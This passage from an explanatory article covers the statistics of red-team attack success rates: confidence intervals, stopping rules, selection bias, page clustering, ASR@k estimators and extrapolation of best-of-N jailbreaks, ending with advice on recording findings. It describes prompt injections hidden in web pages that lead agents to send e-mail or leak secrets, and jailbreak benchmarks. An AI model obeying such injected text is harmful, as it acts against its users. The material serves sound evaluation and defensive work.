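Published comparisons have the same problem on a larger scale. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used sets of harmful prompts typically contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. The interval is calculated the same way for different prompts as for repeats of one attack. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the exact interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A rival method that scored 55% on its own 150 prompts might be better, worse or equally good.

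Beyer and colleagues applied this to a claim by OpenAI researchers that the reasoning model o1 refused more harmful requests than existing models and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. They compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimating the counts from a published chart. Of 250 harmless prompts, o1 handled 232 correctly and Sonnet 222. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard.

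The gap looked much firmer on 313 harmful prompts, where an automated judge counted 274 correct refusals against 247. Chance would produce such a gap only about 0.4% of the time. But when people labelled the responses, the rates were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's larger internal tests still support the overall conclusion.

Beyer and colleagues' tests were less sensitive than they could have been because they treated the two models' results as unrelated, although both models had answered the same prompts. Miller recommends comparing models prompt by prompt. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this comparison cancels out the shared difficulty. A red team can do this if it keeps its logs, but Beyer and colleagues could not have done it from a chart.

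Beyer and colleagues also defend small samples in some cases, because strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt and a small set of prompts can be enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeded on all 50 prompts, for example, the exact interval would run from 93% to 100%, which would be enough to call the attack effective. Measuring low success rates or detecting small differences takes far more data.

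### Stopping at the first success

A larger sample doesn't help if the way the team chooses what to report favours high success counts. This probably happens most often when a tester repeats an attack until it works and then writes "worked on the third try", which the reader takes to mean a success rate of about 33%.

Suppose the true rate is 8%. On average the tester needs 12.5 tries, and 1/12.5 is 8%, so the method looks sound. But each report contains one success divided by its own number of tries, and the average of those fractions is much higher:

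$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,(1-p)^{n-1}p = \frac{-p \ln p}{1-p} \approx 22\%$$

Suppose an attack works 8% of the time and each tester stops at the first success. The 8% of testers who succeed on the first try will report a rate of 100%, while a tester who needs 40 tries will report 2.5%, only 5.5 points below the true rate. The low reports therefore don't offset the high ones, and the average report is too high. About 63% of testers will report a rate above 8%.

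Even when it is read correctly, a single success gives little information about how often an attack works. "Worked on the third try" is compatible with any true success rate from about 0.8% to 84%.

Waiting for more successes reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the team behind the e-mail finding had planned to stop at the fourth success and reached it on run 50, the unbiased estimate would be 3 of 49, or 6.1%, instead of 8%. It is simpler to leave the first success out of the count, as the discovery, and then do a number of runs fixed in advance. A report should also state any stopping rule, because a reader can't work it out from "4 of 50".

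### Reporting the best of many attacks

Red teams usually try many attacks and report those that worked best. Suppose a team writes 100 attacks that all have a true rate of 5%, and tries each one 10 times. Any particular attack has only about a 1.2% chance of succeeding 3 or more times. With 100 attacks, though, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0115)^{100} \approx 69\%$$

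On average, the best-looking attack of the 100 succeeds in 2.8 of its 10 runs. The team would report a success frequency of about 28% for an attack that works 5% of the time, even though it counted every run honestly. A confidence interval for those 10 runs would not correct this, because the calculation assumes that the team chose the attack before seeing the results.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it for systems that generate several changes to themselves and keep the best-scoring one. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates and with the share of the differences between their scores that is due to noise. It is therefore worst when a red team tries many attacks and runs each only a few times, which is very common.

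The remedy is to run the chosen attack again and report only the new runs. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes doing this while improving the software around a model. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were selected, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. In an earlier attempt, one lucky score became the baseline, and the next eight candidates failed to beat it. A red team could make the opposite mistake by comparing the 28% from the selection stage with 5% after a fix, which would credit the fix with an improvement that a second measurement would have shown without it.

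The same bias may partly explain why many successful attacks from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues failed when the organisers tried them again. It can also affect programs that write jailbreaks, because these usually accept a prompt as soon as it has worked once, as Monteuuis and colleagues point out in *The Great Pretender*. They propose requiring several successes in a row, similar to their ten-verdict rule for judges. That would discard the e-mail attack, which has almost no chance of working even five times in a row. Fresh runs correct the estimate without discarding real attacks that work rarely.

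### Ten repeats on five pages

All 50 runs in the e-mail finding used the same web page, so the interval of 2.2% to 19.2% describes the attack on that page. Finding out how often the hidden text would work on other pages requires testing it on other pages. Suppose the team had instead put the text on 5 pages and done 10 runs on each, again with 4 successes in total.

If all 4 successes came from one page, the team would have learned mostly that one page in five was vulnerable. Runs on the same page share its layout and wording, so the seventh run on a page adds less new information than the first run on a new one. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

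$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per page, and $\rho$ is a correlation that measures how much more alike results are within a page than across pages. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. If $\rho = 0$, the team's 50 runs are all independent. If $\rho = 1$, each page either always works or never does, the design effect is 10, and the 50 runs are only as informative as 5 independent ones.

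When all 4 successes are on one page, the standard estimate of $\rho$ is about 0.33. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.33, or about 4, so the 50 runs give about as much information as 12 or 13 independent runs. The interval for the rate across pages would run from under 1% to above 35%. If the 4 successes had come from four different pages, there would be no sign of clustering in the data, and the original interval would be a reasonable guide.

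Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on ordinary maths problems. A small model repeatedly answered each problem in a benchmark that contains many variants of each problem template. When Qiu drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the typical error in the score was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that assumed independence were about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

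The loss is sometimes smaller. When Qiu drew coding tasks from different software repositories, the repository explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Drawing 40 tasks from 2 repositories instead of at random raised the typical error from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for prompt injections on different web pages, so a red team has to estimate $\rho$ from its own logs.

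Miller brought the usual correction, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. He also shows that repeating the same questions soon stops helping. If question difficulty is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, asking each question 10 times reduces the variance of the average score to 40% of its original value, while using 10 times as many questions reduces it to 10%.

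*PACE* (2026), a paper on defending agents, uses a related correction. When several attacks share a task, it calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks rather than single attacks.

Neither correction works well with 5 pages, because 5 pages are too few to estimate how much pages differ. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were still too small when there was little data. Qiu found that resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, but 0% of the time when all tasks came from a single repository, since there was nothing to resample. It is better to spread the runs over more pages when planning the test. Fifty pages with one run each give a much better estimate of the average rate across pages, though one run per page can't show which pages are vulnerable.

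### How many runs a given precision takes

Before testing, a team can turn the standard error around to find the number of runs it needs. If the true rate is about $p$ and the team wants the 95% interval to reach no further than $d$ on either side, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

This is the normal approximation again, but it is good enough for planning if the test is expected to produce at least a dozen or so successes. Halving the width takes four times as many runs.

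For rare attacks, $d$ should be set as a fraction of the rate. An error of 5 percentage points hardly matters for an attack that works half the time, but it makes an estimate of 1% useless. Estimating a low rate to within half its value takes about 15 successes, and to within a fifth takes nearly 100. The e-mail finding has 4 successes. Estimating its rate to within half its value, or between 4% and 12%, would take about 180 runs.

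Few teams can do this many runs for every attack. If all 384 attacks in the experiment by Freenor and colleagues had worked 1% of the time, measuring each to within half its rate would have taken about 580,000 runs instead of 19,200. It makes more sense to screen many attacks with a few runs each, then do fresh runs on those where a more precise rate could change a decision.

| True success probability | Runs to estimate it to within half its value | Runs to estimate it to within a fifth of its value |
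|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 (25% to 75%) | 96 (40% to 60%) |
| 10% | 140 (5% to 15%) | 860 (8% to 12%) |
| 1% | 1,500 (0.5% to 1.5%) | 9,500 (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| 0.1% | 15,400 (0.05% to 0.15%) | 96,000 (0.08% to 0.12%) |

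## From one attempt to many attempts

An attack that works 8% of the time will more likely than not work at least once in ten attempts. The red team behind the e-mail finding can calculate that chance from the single-attempt rate if every attempt has the same probability of success and no attempt affects another. These assumptions are reasonable for one attack on one page, but poor for the averages that companies publish about whole models.

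### At least one success in k attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. The chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For the e-mail attack, 0.92¹⁰ is about 0.43, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 57%. An attacker would need 9 attempts for a better than even chance and 36 for a 95% chance. When $k$ times $p$ is small, the chance of at least one success is almost exactly $k$ times $p$. For example, an attack that works 0.2% of the time has about a 3% chance of working at least once in 15 attempts.

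The uncertainty in the 8% is easier to see over repeated attempts. For ten attempts, the formula turns the exact interval of 2.2% to 19.2% into one of 20% to 88%, so the red team can conclude little more than that ten attempts might well be enough for the attack to succeed.

The chance of at least one success approaches 100% as attempts accumulate, unless $p$ is exactly zero. People sometimes forget this exception when they argue that a persistent attacker always gets in. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people e-mailed an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret, and none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the average attempt had worked even 0.1% of the time, at least one success would have been almost certain. The 95% upper bound on the average success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%, for that agent and the kinds of e-mail people sent it. The agent's instructions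 told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an e-mail, and the same model might do worse in another set-up.

### When the targets differ

Suppose the red team tests its hidden text on many web pages, and the text never works on half of them and works 16% of the time on the other half, so the average is still 8%. With ten attempts per page, the attack has an 83% chance of working at least once on each vulnerable page. It therefore succeeds on about 41% of all pages, instead of the 57% expected if every page had an 8% rate. More attempts can't raise that share above 50%, because half the pages are not vulnerable.

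| Pages in the set (average rate 8% in every row) | 1 attempt per page | 10 attempts per page | 50 attempts per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack works 8% of the time on every page | 8% | 57% | 98% |
| It works 16% of the time on half the pages and never on the rest | 8% | 41% | 50% |
| It always works on 8% of the pages and never on the rest | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Early successes come mostly from the easy pages, so after a few attempts the pages on which the attack has not yet worked are mostly hard ones, and further attempts add less than the average rate would suggest. Because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, its average across pages is at least as large as its value at the average $p$. Putting the average rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ therefore gives the highest success rate that independent repeats could produce, and differences between pages can only lower it.

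The formula works with an average success rate if the attacker moves to a new target every time. Feng and colleagues derive this for a stream of harmful requests drawn at random. Someone who makes one attempt on each of ten random pages from the mixed set has an 8% chance of success each time, and so a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who attacks a single random page ten times has a 41% chance if the kind of page is unknown. A company would use the 57% to judge whether an attack will hit anyone at all, and the 41% to estimate what share of pages an attacker could exploit with ten attempts at each.

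The version of the e-mail finding with ten runs on each of five pages shows how large the gap can be. If all 4 successes came from one page, the attack worked there in 4 of 10 runs. Ten more attempts on that page would almost certainly succeed at least once, but the attack might never work on the other four pages. In that case, ten attempts per page would produce a success on only about 20% of pages.

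### Repeating an attack and trying others

An extra attempt can repeat the same attack or try a different one, and this choice can greatly change the chance of success. Suppose a red team has ten wordings of an injection, and on a given page one always works and the other nine never do. If the team picks a wording at random and sends it ten times, it has a 10% chance of success. If it sends each wording once, it is certain to succeed. If each wording instead worked 10% of the time, both approaches would give 65%, the same figure the formula gives for an average rate of 10%. Varied attacks can therefore exceed the formula's figure, but repeats of a randomly chosen attack can't. An ASR@10 is hard to interpret unless the report states what changed between attempts.

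In the test where the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, CAISI tried each attack 25 times without changing it. The target was an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments such as an office, a bank and a travel service, where the agent encounters an injection while carrying out a user's task. In about a fifth of cases, the attack failed all 25 times. If every case had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 straight failures would happen less than once in a billion runs. The true success rate in most of the cases with no successes was probably below about 11%, because a case at that rate would produce 25 straight failures only about 5% of the time.

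New attacks made more difference than repetition. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote injections for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and others to test them. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time and also worked in the other environments. The two experiments used different tasks, so the gains of 70 percentage points from new attacks and 23 from repetition are not strictly comparable, and the model is two years old. But a team that had only repeated the old attack 25 times would have learned how much repetition helps that attack and very little about what a better attacker could do.

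### Checking the formula against published rates

Several published tests report success rates at more than one number of attempts. The table compares those rates with the formula's predictions, which assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others.

| Model tested | Rate at 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeated attacks | 57% | 25 | 100% | 80% |
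| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The rates The Decoder reports for Opus 4.5 come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model lists this benchmark separately from tests with adaptive attackers, who change their approach based on what the model does. The formula is off by less than 5 percentage points at ten attempts and by 36 at 100. Using the measured ten-attempt rate of 33.6% would hardly have improved the estimate for 100 attempts, since ten rounds of ten attempts at that rate would still give 98%.

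A mixture like the half-vulnerable set of pages fits all three rates. If the attacks worked 7.5% of the time on 63% of the targets and never on the other 37%, the success rate would be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100. Many other mixtures could also fit these rates, so the 37% weren't necessarily safe, and attacks might have succeeded on some of them by 1,000 attempts. But a buyer who saw only the 4.7% could not have known whether a persistent attacker would succeed on 63% of the targets or on practically all of them.

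Schneier's rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the benchmark used to measure them has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and control of graphical interfaces. It replaced the older benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached its limit. The apparent drop from 33.6% within ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% within 15 for Opus 5 therefore reflects a change of benchmark as well as a change of model.

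The measured rates at 15 attempts are again below what the formula gives, and rounding does not explain the gap. A rate printed as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, but the formula would still give 2.2%, above the measured 2.0%. Some scenarios must have been easier to attack than others. If every scenario counts equally, the results for Opus 5 would roughly fit attacks that succeed 5.6% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27, but they would also fit success rates spread much more evenly across scenarios. A company that uses its agent in only one of those scenarios would want to see that scenario's rate, since the average could be far above or below it.

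The success rate within 15 attempts distinguishes models with low attack success rates better than the rate at one attempt. At one attempt, the rates were 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5. Because those figures are rounded, Opus 4.8 could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7 times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%, which narrows the range to about 2.7 or 2.8 times. On the same benchmark, the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, reached 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0%.

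### Current rates within 15 attacks

More recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on new models. In December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's best and worst prompt-injection results. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks got through was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models did almost as well as the two Gemini models.

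The 15 attacks were all different, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, so the rates don't show what repeating one attack would achieve. The average success rate for a single attack can't be higher than the rate within 15 attacks or lower than one fifteenth of it, so it lies between 0.15% and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and between 6.3% and 94.3% for Nemotron. Ranking Argon's 2.3% against Opus 5's 2.0% would be unwise, because Gray Swan now uses version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark and the attacks may have changed.

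The tracker also has results from a public competition in November 2026, in which attackers differed at least as strikingly as targets did. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. If everyone had sent the average number of messages, each with a 2.8% chance of success, everyone would have succeeded many times. In fact, only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably matters too. Gray Swan counts each user message in this competition as an attempt, so the 2.8% is not comparable with the 3.2% success rate that Dziemian and colleagues reported, which counts whole chats.

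### Estimating ASR@k from recorded runs

A red team that has logged its runs can estimate success within $k$ attempts without assuming that all targets are alike. It works out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs, drawn from the log for one target, contain at least one success. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, that share is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The numerator counts the groups that contain only failures, and the denominator counts all groups. Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed this estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure how likely it was that at least one of $k$ generated programs would be correct. For the e-mail finding, with 4 successes in 50 runs, it gives a 60% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

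Putting the observed 8% into the simple formula gives 57%. This method is biased because the formula is nonlinear, so its estimates would be too low on average if the test were repeated many times. Chen and colleagues proposed an estimator that is right on average. With only 4 successes, though, either estimate could be far from the truth, and that uncertainty is a bigger problem than the bias.

The choice of estimator matters much more for a set of attacks. In the earlier comparison of five attacks, the counts in 50 runs were 4, 25, 1, 0 and 0. For ten attempts, the estimates are 60%, almost 100%, 20%, 0% and 0%, which average 36%. A team that pooled the runs into a single rate of 12% and applied the formula would report 72%. The correct method is to calculate each attack's estimate separately and then average them.

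The method needs at least as many runs as attempts, so 50 runs give no estimate for 100 attempts. For 50 attempts, those runs give an estimate of 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did. A team that wants an estimate for more attempts than it has runs must make an assumption about the rates it could not measure.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, a program sends varied versions of a harmful request until one gets a harmful answer. N is the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER for this attack. In their model, each attempt draws a new version of the request, a new response and, if the judge is random, a new verdict.

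If we extrapolate by putting each request's observed frequency into the formula and averaging the results, a set with many requests that rarely succeed will look much safer than it is. This method counts a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, but its true success rate could be 0.3%. At that rate, it would have about a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and about a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000.

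SABER models the requests' success probabilities as following a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The density at a rate $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, and the mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, many requests have rates close to zero. SABER fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the success counts for all requests together, so the requests with a few successes help show how many of the requests with none probably have small positive rates.

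Under this assumption, the share of requests that remain unbroken after many attempts follows a power law:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Ten times as many attempts always multiply the unbroken share by $10^{-\alpha}$. The version that worked best in most cases takes the measured success rate after $n$ attempts as its starting point:

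$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the second factor is about 0.5 for 1,000 attempts, so about 20% would remain unbroken and ASR@1000 would be about 80%. Success grows faster when $\alpha$ is larger. One passage in the paper has this backwards, but the formulas are clear.

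Feng and colleagues tested the predictions on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to closely approximate the true ASR@1000. They then predicted ASR@1000 from a sample of 100 of those attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the results for the 12 combinations average 1.66.) The largest error was about 6 points, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

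Rankings of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. A model trained to write adversarial text had a higher first-attempt success rate against GPT-4.1-mini than a program that randomly altered letters. By 15 attempts the random program was ahead, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. Ten times as many attempts removed about 57% of the remaining failures for the random program (fitted $\alpha$ = 0.37), but only about 31% for the trained model ($\alpha$ = 0.16). The trained model seems to work often on some requests and almost never on others. If real attackers can automate their attempts, a developer who compared the two attacks with a single attempt each would have misjudged which was the greater threat.

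The Beta distribution passed statistical tests in 9 of the 12 combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with rates near 0% or 100%. A Beta distribution gives no request a rate of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which some share of requests is unbreakable and success levels off below 100%. The rates for Opus 4.5 look more like this extension than the plain power law. A decision about a fix depends heavily on whether the curve levels off, but no test with a limited number of attempts can settle that.

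SABER needs fairly few attempts. About 800 for each combination of attack, model and judge gave an average error of 3.0 points when split into 10 attempts on each of 80 requests, and 3.4 points when split into 5 on each of 159. But the tests covered only one collection of requests and two modest models. None of them involved agents or prompt injection, so a team that applied SABER to the e-mail attack would be relying on an untested assumption that it works there too.

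### How well the power law holds

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law, using a model from the physics of glass. In this model, each harmful request has its own barrier between a safe and an unsafe response, and each variation of the wording adds another random barrier. The success probabilities across requests are then roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely low rates than a Beta distribution. As the number of attempts N grows, the share of requests that have never succeeded therefore shrinks faster, and the exponent in the power law keeps growing instead of staying at $\alpha$.

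Biroli tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests. The design separated two kinds of attempt that most studies mix. For each request, the experiment produced 100 variations and took 300 responses to each one. This makes it possible to compare new variations with repeats of the same variation. If $p$ is the success probability for one variation of one request, the overall success rate with $N$ variations and $M$ responses to each is

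$$\text{ASR@}(N,M)=\left\langle 1-\left[\left\langle(1-p)^M\right\rangle_{\text{variations}}\right]^N\right\rangle_{\text{requests}}$$

The angle brackets stand for averages. The inner average captures the disadvantage of repetition, since a bad variation keeps failing when repeated. The outer average captures the same kind of loss from differences between targets, as in the example with the pages. In Biroli's fits, a few repeats of a variation helped about as much as the same number of new variations. Repeats began to help less at somewhere between 6 and 15 responses for three of the four models with safety training, and almost at once for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

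For the main comparison, Biroli fitted both approaches to at most 100 variations and used them to predict the unbroken share for up to 10,000, with one response per variation. On two Qwen models, predictions from Biroli's approach were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from SABER's Beta distribution were off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

SABER's disadvantage is smaller in practice than this suggests. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 variations and differed only where fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests remained unbroken. Both would have reported a success rate above 99.9%. The difference matters more when many requests remain unbroken. Under a stricter judge, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer during the experiment. A twofold error there could mean predicting that 5%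 of requests remain safe when the true share is 10%.

Biroli also measured the exponent directly and found that it rose from 0.1 at two variations to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. This is good evidence against a fixed power law at small numbers of attempts, but weaker evidence against a Beta distribution, whose exponent also rises until N is far above $\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 2.5 and $\beta$ at 45, the exponent would rise from 0.1 at two attempts to 1.7 at 100 and 2.4 at 1,000. The direct comparison of predictions is therefore the more convincing part of the case. Feng and colleagues inadvertently support it, since their remaining errors were more often underestimates of attack success, as a rising exponent would produce.

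Halder and colleagues (2026) reported that at very large numbers of attempts, the attack failure rate falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test. Once every request except the hardest has almost certainly succeeded at least once, the curve describes only that request, for which the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ is exact. When Biroli recalculated the curve with smaller random subsets of the requests, the exponential part began after fewer attempts.

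The judge is a serious weakness in these results. In a blind check of 500 responses, a human reader agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful verdicts on one of the Qwen models, and with 79% of the stricter judge's. The absolute rates under the main judge are therefore a poor measure of real harm. The comparison between the two approaches still holds, since Biroli's predictions were also better under the stricter judge and when both judges had to agree. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an attacker on a hosted service can't do, although a check with altered letters gave a similar pattern.

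A team that wants to estimate the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 can reasonably use either method and expect the result to be accurate to within several percentage points. For 10,000 attempts, Biroli's method has the better record, but that record covers only small open models. The same analysis also suggests that models, like attacks, can change rank as attempts accumulate. A model whose barriers vary widely from request to request will fail sooner on its easy requests, and later on its hardest ones, than a more uniform model with the same average barrier.

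### Rare failures across many different requests

A model in public use also receives a vast number of different requests, nearly all of which have a negligible chance of producing a particular harmful behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated that chance for each request in a small test. They found that the highest chance in a sample grows predictably with the number of requests, and used this trend to forecast failures across up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

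An average would be misleading here. If one request in a million has a 50% chance of producing the behaviour and the others have none, the average rate is 0.00005%, and a test of 1,000 random requests will miss the dangerous one 99.9% of the time. The forecast would also miss an isolated case like this, because the method depends on the highest values rising smoothly as the sample grows. It works best when the small test already includes somewhat dangerous requests, from which it can extrapolate to the very dangerous ones.

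## Recording a finding so that others can reproduce its frequency

People who receive a finding usually have to check its log of runs against runs of their own. If an attack works only sometimes, they should try to reproduce its success rate, because the same output may never come up again. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models tried to break into one unchanging, vulnerable system. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs and had a full success rate of 56%. Someone repeating the experiment might never see most of those paths again, but should get a rate near 56%.

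According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the staff who handle bug reports sometimes can't reproduce a fault even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. When their own tries fail, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault appears about once in a hundred tries and they should keep going. A reporter can save them much of this guessing by writing down how many tries succeeded, out of how many, and under what conditions.

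### What to write down

The record should start with the exact model version, the company serving it and the date of the runs. "The latest model" may mean a different model next month. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that even the same model can behave differently between providers, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

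The record should include the full system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the agent's tools and the safeguards in force. For example, the red team's agent might be able to send e-mail freely, while the copy tested by the report's recipient asks the user for confirmation first. The recipient would then count no successes and might wrongly conclude that the report was false.

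Sampling settings matter even when they are left at their defaults. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, decisions to refuse a request flipped between random seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The paper also reports that its judge's temperature was left at the service's default of 1.0. Recording the default value is useful because a provider can change it and a reader can't look up the old one.

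The record should include the attack and describe how the team chose it. A reader who doesn't know whether the team tried one wording or a hundred can't tell whether selection has inflated the success count.

Testers easily overlook the starting state, meaning everything the agent finds when a run begins. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that a file of defensive instructions in the project folder cut the success rate of injections from 25.7% to 10.2%. The paper also recommends committing planted files to version control, a step it describes as easy to miss, and avoiding folder names that reveal a security test. In the e-mail finding, a mailbox full of messages called "test 1" and "test 2" could also reveal the test.

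A finding should list runs that ended in an error separately from successes and attempts. In the 400-run experiment, the testers' software did not retry when the server for Anthropic's Claude was overloaded, so Claude's measured completion rate was lower than it would have been without those errors. Counting how often the agent read the planted text also helps, because an agent that read it in all 50 runs and obeyed it 4 times needs a different fix from one that read it in 5 runs and obeyed it 4 times. In the second case, putting the text where the agent always reads it might raise the success rate to 80%. The rule for when to stop testing should appear next to the count of successes and attempts.

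The record should include the rule used to judge success, or the judge model and its prompt, along with the judge's error rates. Readers can then correct the success count or disregard it. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% for the automated judge in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. If the false-unsafe rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, an attack that never works would appear to succeed in about 15 of 50 runs.

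The team should keep the transcripts of failed runs as well as successful ones. Runs marked as failures may include successes that the judge missed, or near misses such as an agent that drafted the e-mail but didn't send it. With the full set of transcripts, someone who prefers another definition of success can also rescore the runs without paying for new ones.

Finally, the cost per attempt helps readers estimate what a retest will cost and, for some attacks, how many tries an attacker can afford. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, ranks models by an attacker's costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its estimates of the cost to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably differed more than a hundredfold.

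The table sets a full record of the e-mail finding beside a poor one. The details are invented, like the finding.

| Field | Adequate record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Dated model version, served by its developer; all runs on 12 March 2026 | "The current model" |
| System prompt, tools, safeguards | Full prompt attached; browser and e-mail tools on; injection filter on; no confirmation before sending | Missing |
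| Sampling settings | Temperature 1 (the product's default); no seed set | Missing |
| Attack and how the team chose it | Page file attached; best of 12 wordings in a first round of 5 runs each | "Hidden text on a web page" |
| Starting state | New session, no memory, same copy of a realistic 200-message mailbox | Missing |
| Successes and attempts | 4 of 50 (95% interval 2.2% to 19.2%); agent read the hidden text in all 50; no errors | "Works sometimes" |
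| Stopping rule | 50 fresh runs, fixed in advance; first round not counted | Missing |
| Judge | A rule checks outgoing mail; a person read all 50 transcripts and agreed each time | Missing |
| Transcripts | All 50, with times | A screenshot of one success |
| Cost | $0.12 and one minute per run | Missing |

The full record contains a working attack, so the team can't share it with everyone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), distinguishes between what evaluators may tell the public, what they may tell trusted bodies such as governments, and what they may tell the developer. The developer may need the details to fix the flaw, while a public version should leave out anything that would help an attacker. For the e-mail finding, the team could publish the count, the settings and the judge's error rates but keep the page file and the transcripts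 private.

### What guidance and tools provide

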